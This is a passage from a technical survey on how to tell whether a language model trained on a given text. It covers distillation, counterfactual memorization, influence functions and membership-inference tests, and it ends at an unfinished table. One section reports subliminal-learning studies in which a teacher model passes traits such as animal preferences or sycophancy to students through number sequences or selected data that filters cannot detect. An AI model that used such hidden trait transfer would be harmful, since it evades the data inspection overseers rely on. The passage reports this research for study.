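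In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages. They then trained students with 1.4 billion parameters by soft and hard distillation, and an ordinary model of the same size directly on the passages. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not. The soft-distilled student memorized 18 of these, and the hard-distilled student 50.

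Both students saw some of the original text directly. The soft-distilled student read the original passages, with the teacher supplying the target probabilities. The hard-distilled student received the first 50 tokens of each original, followed by the teacher's most likely continuation. If the teacher had memorized a passage, that continuation began with the original's next 50 tokens, so the student's training data contained the first 100 tokens of all 1,955 passages word for word. An exact-match rule would count those tokens as members. The student could reproduce only 2.6% of the passages, but an ordinary model of its size had already failed to memorize them, so the low figure is weak evidence that distillation itself keeps a teacher's data from the student.

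The same experiments included synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-v2 dataset. The ordinary model memorized 0.0091% of the synthetic passages, compared with 0.17% of the web passages. The figure for synthetic passages doesn't measure how much of any source page reached the model.

The evidence from machine translation is less reassuring. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on source sentences paired with a teacher's translations. The teacher reproduced only 18.4% of the original translations exactly, so the rest were not in the students' training data. Yet the students reproduced 3.4% more of the originals than models of the same size that had trained on all of them. A good translation is often predictable from its source sentence, so some of these matches don't require memorization.

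Dankers and Raunak therefore also looked for translations that a model could produce in full after reading at most three quarters of the source sentence. These were 57% more common in the students, as a share of the translations reproduced. The students also memorized the teacher's own wording in this way, in more cases than they memorized wording from the original data. The two studies differ in task, models and measure of memorization, so neither gives a general rate of inheritance.

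A student can even recover data that it never received in any wording. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher on random data, which it could only memorize. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the items and tested them on the rest. In some settings, the students were perfectly accurate on the items they had never received, because the probabilities contained enough information to reconstruct the teacher's whole function, including its answers to those items. Since the data were random, the recovered items shared no content with the ones the student received, so no content-based definition would count them as members.

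*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) reports a related leak from on-policy distillation. The student writes its own text, and the teacher, which has been given additional records, supplies the probabilities for the next token. The researchers could find evidence of which records the teacher had been given by comparing the student's probabilities with those of similar models trained without those records.

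### Traits without content

Cloud and colleagues described a more surprising form of transfer in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A trait passes from teacher to student through data that have no connection with it in meaning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure and repeated it with open models:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
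2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal. The student starts as the same model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after training on 10,000 number sequences.

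The effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, but vanished when all the parameters were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student was trained with a system prompt that named ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under the model's default prompt. Other work suggests that the effect is not limited to number sequences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight further fine-tuning tasks, though in a summarization task a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely and a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

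The student usually has to start from the same base model as the teacher. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar shift. Different models represent concepts by different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict the numbers does little to help another. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) dispute part of this account in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, because they found no such shift in students whose teachers had received an instruction.

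Hadley and Gultepe's other results support the view that the signal has nothing to do with meaning. They added random noise to the parameters of the shared starting model. This should weaken any signal that relies on learned associations between numbers and animals, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They also cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect. A definition based on content would count the original and the paraphrase as the same data, although only the original carries the trait.

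A teacher model can pass on more than a preference in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary function that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher then extended lists of words and answered general instructions, and the researchers removed every text that contained digits or words related to the task. A student trained on the remaining texts accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the examples. The student learned the function only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities. Training on the text alone taught it the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function. For counting letters, which the student could already do, though badly, training on the teacher's text alone raised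 accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student without writing any of the text the student trains on. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, passed a trait to a student through the scores that a judge model gave to the student's own answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model scored 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and researchers kept the 25,000 that best conveyed a trait such as sycophancy. The trait grew stronger in all five students trained on the selected pairs, including four unrelated to the scoring model. In this method, the trait depends on which texts the researchers chose, so a search that checks the texts one at a time would not find it.

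### Should second-hand exposure count as "seeing"?

There is a good case for not counting second-hand text. The web now contains a great deal of text written by models, so if a model has seen whatever its sources learned from, almost every new model has seen almost everything that earlier models trained on, and we learn little from the claim. The claim would also be nearly impossible to check, since the student's developer often has no access to the teacher's corpus. If the claim required a detectable effect on the student, the answer could change with the fine-tuning method or the system prompt, as it did for the students that learned to prefer wolves.

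The main objection to a narrow definition of "seen" is that it makes evasion easy. A developer could run a newspaper's archive through a paraphrasing model, train on the results, and truthfully say that its model had never seen the articles. But widening the definition is a poor remedy, because it would also cover a developer who had never heard of the newspaper and had merely trained on the output of another company's chatbot. It is better to ask developers whether any of the training data was made from the articles, since the one who paraphrased the archive would have to answer yes.

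A definition that excludes indirect exposure still counts text that reaches the model intact. If a teacher model reproduces the flood-wall article word for word and a student model trains on that output, the article is in the student's corpus, even though a model generated the copy. If the teacher paraphrases the article, keeping the same facts, the article is a member only under a content-based definition, as in situation (c). If the teacher was exposed to the article and then generated number sequences, the article is not a member under any of these definitions, even if training on the numbers changed the student.

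## Did the text change what the model learned?

Training on nothing but numbers can make a student model prefer wolves, so data can change a model in ways that comparing texts would not reveal. A causal definition of membership instead compares models, and counts a text as seen if the model would have been different without it.

Taken literally, this definition includes almost every text in the corpus, because each training step moves the parameters at least slightly. A useful definition has to specify which behaviour to compare and how large the difference must be. Researchers usually compare how well the model predicts the text itself.

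### With the text and without it

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a score. For a text x, it is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the corpus, A(S) is the model that training procedure A produces from it, and M measures how well the model predicts x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues set M to the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly when given the real tokens before each one. A score of 0.3 means that models trained on x correctly predict an average of 30 percentage points more of its tokens than models trained without it.

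The averages are necessary because even two models trained on the same data differ. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the texts in random order, and with a single pair of models this noise would hide the effect of one text. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models on each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. Separate sets of about 96 models were enough to produce closely matching rankings.

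Unusual text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and pages that mix languages. A press notice entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of specific events came next, and a story about a Texas student's suspension from school scored 0.28. Text built from templates scored lowest. An automated notice about new stock options, which exists in many versions with different company names, scored 0.04.

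Some texts scored low because they were easy to predict without training on them, and others because they were so garbled that even the models trained on them predicted them badly. The scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary pretraining, because each model went through its data 60 times and the scores rose with every extra pass.

### The effect of one text on another

The same models can show how much training on x helps with a different text y:

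infl(x → y) = E[M(A(S), y) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), y) | x not in S]

Counterfactual memorization is the special case in which y is x itself. This extension covers situation (b), where the corpus contains only a syndicated copy of the flood-wall article. Zhang and colleagues found a real example in two websites' versions of an Associated Press story about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI. Training on one version raised accuracy on that version by 0.165 and on the other by 0.121. Under an exact-match rule, the second version is a non-member, even though its accuracy gain was almost three quarters as large.

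The influence was much weaker between two reports of the same turkey recall, one far more detailed than the other. The longer report raised accuracy on itself by 0.209 and on the shorter one by 0.036. These are single pairs picked as illustrations, so they don't show the typical effect of a syndicated copy or a second report. Accuracy on most held-out articles hardly depended on any single training document.

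### Why copies hide the effect

About 38,000 of the two million news articles had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). Extraction shows the opposite pattern, since models are more likely to reproduce a text that occurs many times. An article with many copies in the corpus, as in situation (d), could therefore have a score near zero even if the model reproduces it more readily than any other.

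As a simplified example, suppose a model's accuracy on x is 0.9 if its training set contains x or any copy of x, and 0.2 otherwise. The corpus contains x and k copies of it, and each of these texts enters a training set with probability one half.

Models trained on x have an accuracy of 0.9. For models trained without x, the chance that all k copies are also missing is 1/2^k. Their accuracy is 0.2 in that case and 0.9 in every other, which makes an average of 0.9 − 0.7/2^k. Subtracting this from 0.9 gives

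mem(x) = 0.7 / 2^k

If each text enters with probability r instead of one half, the score is 0.7 × (1 − r)^k.

| Copies besides x | Score when r = 1/2 | Score when r = 1/4 | Effect of x and all its copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

The scores depend on r, which the experimenter chooses. In the extreme case, the experimenter removes only x from the full corpus and retrains the model. A single duplicate of x left in the corpus is then enough to bring the score to zero.

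Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Suppose two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would still have broken if only one stone had been thrown, so if we test each throw by checking whether the window would have broken without it, we conclude that neither throw broke the window.

One response is to treat both throws together as the cause. Another is to count a throw as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to break the window. In the example, x alone is enough for an accuracy of 0.9, so x counts as a cause, and so does every copy. This second test gives a sensible answer for the flood-wall article, but it gives the same answer for each of the thousands of pages that carry one standard legal notice. Any of those pages could have taught the model the notice, but we learn little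 about a particular page from that.

### Measuring the whole group

Researchers can apply the first response directly by comparing models trained on the entire near-duplicate family with models trained on none of it. In the example, this gives 0.7 however many copies there are. The causal definition still requires comparing texts, though, because someone has to decide which ones belong to the family, using a similarity rule with a threshold.

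We also can't get the group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. For example, the row with five copies has six texts. If none of them is in the training set, adding any one raises accuracy by 0.7. Those six separate effects sum to 4.2, but adding all six texts together raises accuracy by only 0.7. If all six are present, removing any one changes nothing, so the separate effects sum to zero, but removing all six lowers accuracy by 0.7.

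Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved a version of the second result for linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or plane to data. They considered c identical copies of a data point with leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the fit towards itself. Removing all the copies changes a prediction by

c × (1 − h) / (1 − c × h)

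times as much as removing one. With five copies and a leverage of 0.15, the factor is 17. It grows without limit as h approaches 1/c.

The answer also depends on what "without it" means. Deleting the flood-wall article from the corpus leaves the reprints in place. But if the reporter had never written the article, the reprints and paraphrases would not exist either. This second comparison better fits the idea that the model learned from the reporter's work, because it removes paraphrases of the article but keeps another reporter's independent account of the same press conference. Running that experiment requires knowing which texts derive from the article.

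An alternative is to keep the effects separate and look at all of them. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on question-and-answer records, including each record with probability one half. They then measured the influence of every record on every other. For each of 100 records, they added four near-duplicates, each with one token of the answer replaced at random.

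Training on a unique record lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. But when the researchers gave a model the question from a record, its answer was closer to the original for records with near-duplicates, with an average overlap score of 0.36 out of 1, than for unique records, which averaged 0.07. Judging risk only by each record's effect on itself would therefore make the records with near-duplicates seem safer, even though they were more exposed.

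In the simplified example, the score falls sixteenfold with four copies, but the measured fall was about threefold. The table overstates how fast the score falls because real near-duplicates only partly replace the original, and a further copy can still improve a model's predictions.

The full set of influences reveals such cases. For a unique record, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For a record with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, because several records shared the effect. Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in a standard collection of small photographs. One picture's influence on itself was 0.6680, and a nearly identical picture's influence on it was 0.6681. Searching for small gaps like this can reveal near-duplicates that nobody had listed in advance.

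### A limit on the effect of any one record

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record changes the result of training by much. In its simplest form, a training procedure A satisfies the guarantee with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible models,

P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O)

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Practical versions of the guarantee allow for rare failures. Developers typically achieve the guarantee by capping how much each record can move the parameters in a training step and then adding random noise.

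Zhang and colleagues point out that differential privacy is related to their own score, counterfactual memorization. Both compare training with and without one record, but counterfactual memorization is an average for a particular text, while differential privacy limits the worst case over all records and datasets. If ε is 1 and models trained on x have an accuracy of 0.9 on it, their error rate is 0.1. Without x, the error rate can be at most e × 0.1, or about 0.27, so accuracy is at least 0.73 and x can account for a difference of no more than 0.17.

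The guarantee weakens when a text has copies, because each copy is a separate record. For six records together, ε is 6 instead of 1, and the upper limit on the error rate becomes e^6 × 0.1, or about 40. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee no longer restricts it. A developer could truthfully say that no single record had much effect on the model, even if the model recites an article that appeared in hundreds of records. To protect the article, the developer would have to treat all its copies as one record.

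### Estimating the effect without retraining

Hundreds of training runs are affordable for small models but not for commercial ones. The cost rises quickly even in research. A datamodel is a simple formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's behaviour from the list of examples in its training set. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which fitting datamodels for one collection of small images required training 300,000 models.

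Influence functions avoid retraining. They estimate what would happen if x counted slightly less in training, and then extend that estimate to removing x altogether. Up to a scaling factor, the estimated effect on a text y is

influence(x, y) = g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, which measures how that loss changes with a small change in each parameter. H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the loss over all the training data, and so how strongly the other texts constrain the parameters. A positive result means that removing x should make y harder to predict.

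The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models. H is also far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested two leading methods by deleting random 1% portions of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the correlation between the predicted and actual results was 0.25. For Gemma 2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the predictions were no better than guesses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies that found weak agreement in language models.

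Ilyas and Engstrom's own method works backwards through every step of the training run to compute the exact effect of a small change in each text's weight. It reached correlations of 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma. Because they fixed the random choices made in training, such as the order of the texts, their result concerns one specific model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' score describes what a training procedure does on average. People who ask whether a chatbot saw their article are usually asking about that specific chatbot.

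The method needs a separate backward pass for each prediction, and each pass takes an amount of computation comparable to the original training. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of passes by measuring mixtures of predictions and estimating the individual results from them. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters. Applying it to a commercial model would also require the full details of the training run, which outsiders don't have.

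The near-perfect correlations don't solve the problem of copies, because the predicted effect of deleting a group is still the sum of its members' effects. That sum is badly wrong when all six texts in our example are deleted together, but a random 1% deletion would remove all six only about once in a trillion tries, so the retraining test almost never includes this case. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies influence functions to grammar learning and acknowledges that they may miss an effect that appears only when a whole group of sentences is removed.

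Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for each pair of texts in a group. The correction is large when both texts change the model's behaviour in the same direction. It raised the correlation with the results of retraining by up to 0.67 in tests on groups of similar examples, across six combinations of data and small models. They did not run this comparison for a language model.

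Attribution methods also become less accurate when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK, a widely used method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method fell from 70% to 45%.

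Part of the reason is that the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so a token the model has learned almost perfectly contributes almost nothing. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. For the six methods to which both changes applied, the share of correct documents recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

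It is debatable whether this makes the methods more accurate in the causal sense. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one may change nothing, and a method that scores that document near zero could be right. The benchmark counts all 50 as correct answers, which presupposes that each one deserves credit. Yu and colleagues did find support for the correction when they retrained on a separate set of facts. Deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the old scores and by 40% with the corrected gradient.

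A much cheaper approach needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training text into a beginning p and an ending s, and compute

P(s | p) / P(s)

The numerator is the probability that the model continues p with s. The denominator is the average probability of s after thousands of other beginnings, drawn at random from the training data. A high ratio means s is much more likely after p than after other beginnings. If the ratio is low, the model often produces s after other beginnings too, as it might with "United States of America".

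To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and retrained it without each of 50 sequences in turn. The metric's correlation with counterfactual memorization was 0.71, which is good enough for a rough ranking, and they recommend it only for that. Applied to larger models, the metric classed as merely common 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier measures called memorized.

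The ratio probably differs from counterfactual memorization when the corpus contains copies of a whole article. The ending of the flood-wall article is likely after its own beginning and unlikely after a random one, whether the corpus contains one copy or a hundred. So the ratio should stay high in situation (d), where the counterfactual score falls towards zero. The ratio is more useful to someone worried that the model will recite the article.

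There are many methods for estimating influence, and their accuracy is uneven, so the choice of method can decide a dispute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An estimate of influence is convincing only if its users chose the method in advance and tested it against retraining on a comparable model.

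### Can a text be used without having an effect?

A developer could use the causal definition to argue in its defence that the model never saw the article in any sense that matters, because removing it from the corpus would have made no measurable difference. The obvious objection is that the developer still used the article.

Finding no measurable difference often reflects the limits of the experiment more than the effect of the article. Banaei and colleagues needed many matched papers to detect the small average effect of inserting a paper once. For a single article, noise between training runs can easily hide such an effect. A different measure of behaviour might also reveal an effect that accuracy on the article itself does not.

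Another problem with the defence is that if it works for one article, it works for each of a million articles whose individual effects are equally small, although a model trained on none of them would be far worse. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) show how widely the text that supports a model's knowledge can be spread through a corpus. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text after removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one half.

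Both models answered multiple-choice questions on 3,221 facts. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but more individual answers changed than this suggests. The first model answered about 660 questions correctly, and the second got 261 of those wrong. The totals imply that the second model also gained about 160 correct answers, in part because the deletions made some wrong answers less likely. So it still answered about 400 of the original 660 correctly after the most direct support for them was removed. The filter may have missed some sentences that used other names, and a model can sometimes choose the right answer from general associations. Still, for many of these facts, no single sentence that stated them was necessary, though the model presumably learned them from something in its training data.

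The objection holds for the ordinary meaning of "use" even when a text has no effect on the model. A juror who reads a document and isn't swayed by it has still read it. Similarly, a developer who copies an article, splits it into tokens and runs a training step on it has used it. The developer's records can show this without any retraining.

The causal definition is therefore a poor definition of membership, but the right one for questions about a text's effects. If a model can recite the flood-wall article, only a comparison with models trained without the article and its copies can show whether those texts are the reason. Someone who wants an article deleted usually wants its effects gone too, which is why auditors treat retraining without the data as the standard for deletion. They have to leave out every copy when they retrain, because removing one out of a hundred would change almost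 nothing about the model.

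## What can the model itself reveal about its training data?

Retraining shows how a text affected a model, but outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. A newspaper that suspects a company of training on its archive usually can't search the corpus either, so it has to work with the finished model. If the company has released the parameters, the newspaper can compute the probability the model assigns to each token in an article. If the company offers only a chatbot, the newspaper may see only the text it generates.

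A membership test uses this information to score each text, and classifies the text as a member if its score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, the tester has to see how texts from outside the corpus score. These texts are called controls.

### Why weak tests can look strong

In the simplest test, a text counts as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, describe a test that needs only the model's output. They give the model the first half of a text, collect 50 or 100 continuations, and measure how much of the real second half is made up of word sequences that also appear in those continuations.

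Researchers need examples of members and non-members to measure how well such a test works. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's corpus, so they have to guess which texts it contains. One benchmark treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written after March 2024 as non-members. The output-only test reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 on this benchmark. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles instead, the AUC fell to 0.57. The loss test's AUC for Meta's LLaMA 65B fell from 0.74 to 0.57.

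Articles from 2024 mention people and events that older articles don't, so a test can separate the two groups by date alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that simple classifiers that never queried a model told members from non-members better than the published tests did, even on some benchmarks whose makers had tried to remove such differences.

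However, some of the fall to 0.57 may have occurred because revised Wikipedia articles often keep sentences from the old version, so some non-members may be near-duplicates of members. Hallinan and colleagues required a minimum edit distance between versions, but a revised article can meet it and still share long runs of text with the old one. A high score for such an article is an error under an exact-match definition but may be correct under an n-gram rule.

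Editing members to make controls causes a different problem, because the edit can itself make a sentence harder to predict. Nik Khah took sentences from novels, replaced one word in each with a near-synonym, and checked that the new sentence did not occur in the corpus. OLMo 2 models predicted the original better in more than 90% of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token. This gap most likely arises because the novelist's word fits the sentence better than the substitute, not because the models trained on the original. For the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the gap was no larger for sentences that occurred hundreds of times in the corpus than for those that occurred a few times.

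The stage of training also matters. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests whether a text was used in fine-tuning by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. The test uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong, and divides the total rise in the log-probability of the correct tokens by the total fall. Fine-tuning on a text tends to raise the probability of its tokens even where the model still guesses wrong, so texts used in fine-tuning score higher.

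At a false-positive rate of 1%, this test caught 82.6% of the news texts used to fine-tune all the parameters of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, it caught 1.5%, barely more than chance. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. We therefore can't infer from a good result on a fine-tuned model how well a test will detect pretraining data, where each text has far less influence.

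### A matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues propose a way to choose the threshold that works with any score. The tester collects N controls that match the text in source, format and length, scores them all in the same way, and computes

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the text) / (N + 1)

Suppose the text is a 50-token passage from the flood-wall article, and the score is the probability that the model produces it when given the words before it. As controls, the newspaper has 99 similar passages from articles it published after the developer collected the training data. Two of them score at least as high as the passage, so p = 3/100. If the newspaper decided in advance to accept a false-positive rate of 5%, it can call the passage memorized. To do so at 1%, the passage would have to score higher than every control, which gives p = 1/100, the lowest value possible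 with 99 controls.

The formula works because a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first only one time in a hundred. Passing the test is evidence that the corpus contained the passage or something very close to it, which counts as membership under Cooper and colleagues' tolerance rule.

They applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, whose corpus is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and the end of 2023, all in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The controls gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%. Without them, an investigator would have counted all 7.54% as memorized.

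With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the members, but the false-positive rate was 0.04%. That rate came from a single control, which turned out to be in the training data. Long matches are rarer than short ones but are much better evidence of membership.

The same is true when the score is a probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, while a 50-token continuation needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones to memorization.

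A matched comparison also shows when a procedure succeeds on any text. When OLMo 2 repeated passages from its prompt, it reproduced members 70.1% of the time and non-members 70.6% of the time, so nothing would pass the threshold.

One published method searches for an unusual prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found qualifying prompts for the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

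### How good do the controls have to be?

The false-positive rate is only as reliable as the match between the text and its controls. Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia controls are newer than the members, so some of the date problem remains. It could explain part of the fourfold difference at 10 tokens but is unlikely to explain the eighteenfold difference at 50.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no choice of ordinary controls can solve the problem. (This is not the group that developed counterfactual memorization.) To know how often a test would wrongly flag one particular text, we would need to train the developer's model many times without that text. Controls only measure how often the test flags other texts in the one model we have.

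Suppose a text is easy to predict in half of the training runs that don't include it, while every control is always hard to predict. Judging by the controls, the test seems never to flag a text wrongly, but it would wrongly flag this one half the time.

This objection applies to Cooper and colleagues' method whenever someone chooses the text by hand. Their guarantee covers a text drawn in the same way as the controls, and a newspaper that sues over its most quoted article did not pick that article at random. The objection is weaker for long passages, whose extraction Zhang and colleagues accept as sound evidence because a model is so unlikely to produce them without having trained on them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about small differences in loss, where an unusual text could easily look like training data by chance.

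### Testing a whole book

A single book has no population of similar books to draw controls from, so Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a more recent book by the same author. They moved through both books in overlapping steps, giving the 70B model 50 tokens and computing the probability of the next 50. After removing passages of the newer book that quoted older texts, they used the highest probability among its remaining passages as the threshold.

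For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was about 10⁻²¹. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, so a passage with a probability of about 0.38 for each token would reach it. Passages above this threshold cover 68.5% of the novel. With thresholds set in the same way for the other books, the figure is 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Raising the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000 reduced its coverage only to 55.6%, so most of that coverage comes from passages well above the original threshold.

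This method has no known false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one control book are not independent draws. It also assumes that the author's newer book is about as predictable as the older one. If the newer book is harder to predict, the threshold is too low.

The very low thresholds led Cooper and colleagues to change the definition of extractable memorization. A text now has to meet two conditions. Its score must pass the threshold from the matched comparison, and someone must be able to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. If the model produces the text with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

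1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance within 100,000 attempts, p has to be at least about 0.00003. Passages that reach this level cover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

### What does a failed test show?

The fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. An investigator without access to the corpus could easily have concluded that Meta had not used the book.

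A model's failure to reproduce a passage is almost no evidence that the passage was missing from its training data. In the Wikipedia results, the model failed to reproduce 99.26% of 5,000 passages from its training corpus at 50 tokens. It would fail on about 99.96% of passages that were not in the corpus, so failure is almost equally likely in both cases.

When a test catches nearly all the texts a model was trained on, its failure to flag a text is good evidence that the text was not in the training data. For example, Ilić and colleagues' test caught 99% of the fine-tuning texts in a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Cooper and colleagues say that failure to extract a text is not evidence of absence, which is right for tests with low detection rates. To rely on a negative result, a developer would have to show that the test had a high detection rate on comparable texts and a comparable model.

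### When near-duplicates are in the corpus

Even a well-matched test can go wrong if the corpus contains near-duplicates of the article. In their 2026 study of near-duplicate families, Liu and colleagues measure this by training models under four conditions, which they call worlds: the training data contain neither the article nor its near-duplicates, only the article, only the near-duplicates, or both.

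An ordinary test compares the condition where only the article is present with the condition where neither the article nor its near-duplicates are. It isn't designed for situation (b), where only near-duplicates are present, so it wrongly flagged 99.7% of absent news articles at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment used 128 fine-tuned models and 200 families of syndicated stories from CC-News, a public collection. The test worked as intended for articles without near-duplicates.

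The overall false-positive rate depends on how common such articles are. Let π be the share of non-members that have near-duplicates in the corpus. Then

overall rate = (1 − π) × (rate without near-duplicates) + π × (rate with near-duplicates)

If π is 10%, the test's overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%, instead of the advertised 1%. Metales and colleagues estimate that 18.9% of English news articles have a near-copy at another outlet. If those copies are in the corpus, the error rate is about 20%.

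Removing duplicates from the corpus doesn't fix this. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of two articles as the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two combined. They deleted near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.8, a common threshold, and retrained the models. The test was set to wrongly flag 5% of absent articles, but it still flagged 92% of those whose closest remaining copy had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. Other scores did somewhat better, but even the best wrongly flagged 58%.

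Paraphrases had much less effect. When the researchers replaced the syndicated copies with rewrites that kept the facts but shared almost no 5-grams with the original, the test wrongly flagged 10% of absent articles, twice the intended rate. Each text appeared only once in that fine-tuning data. In another experiment, which trained a smaller model on its data several times, paraphrases were easy to detect. A positive result is therefore usually evidence that the model saw the text's wording, but after heavy fine-tuning it may also reflect a paraphrase, as in situation (c).

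The four conditions also show whether training on the article itself has a detectable effect when its near-duplicates are also in the training data. The table gives the AUC for each comparison, where 0.5 is chance. The near-duplicates were altered pictures for the image classifier, paraphrases for AG News (another collection of news stories), and syndicated copies for CC-News.

| Model | Item alone v. neither | Near-duplicates alone v. neither | Both v. near-duplicates alone |
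|---|---|---|---|
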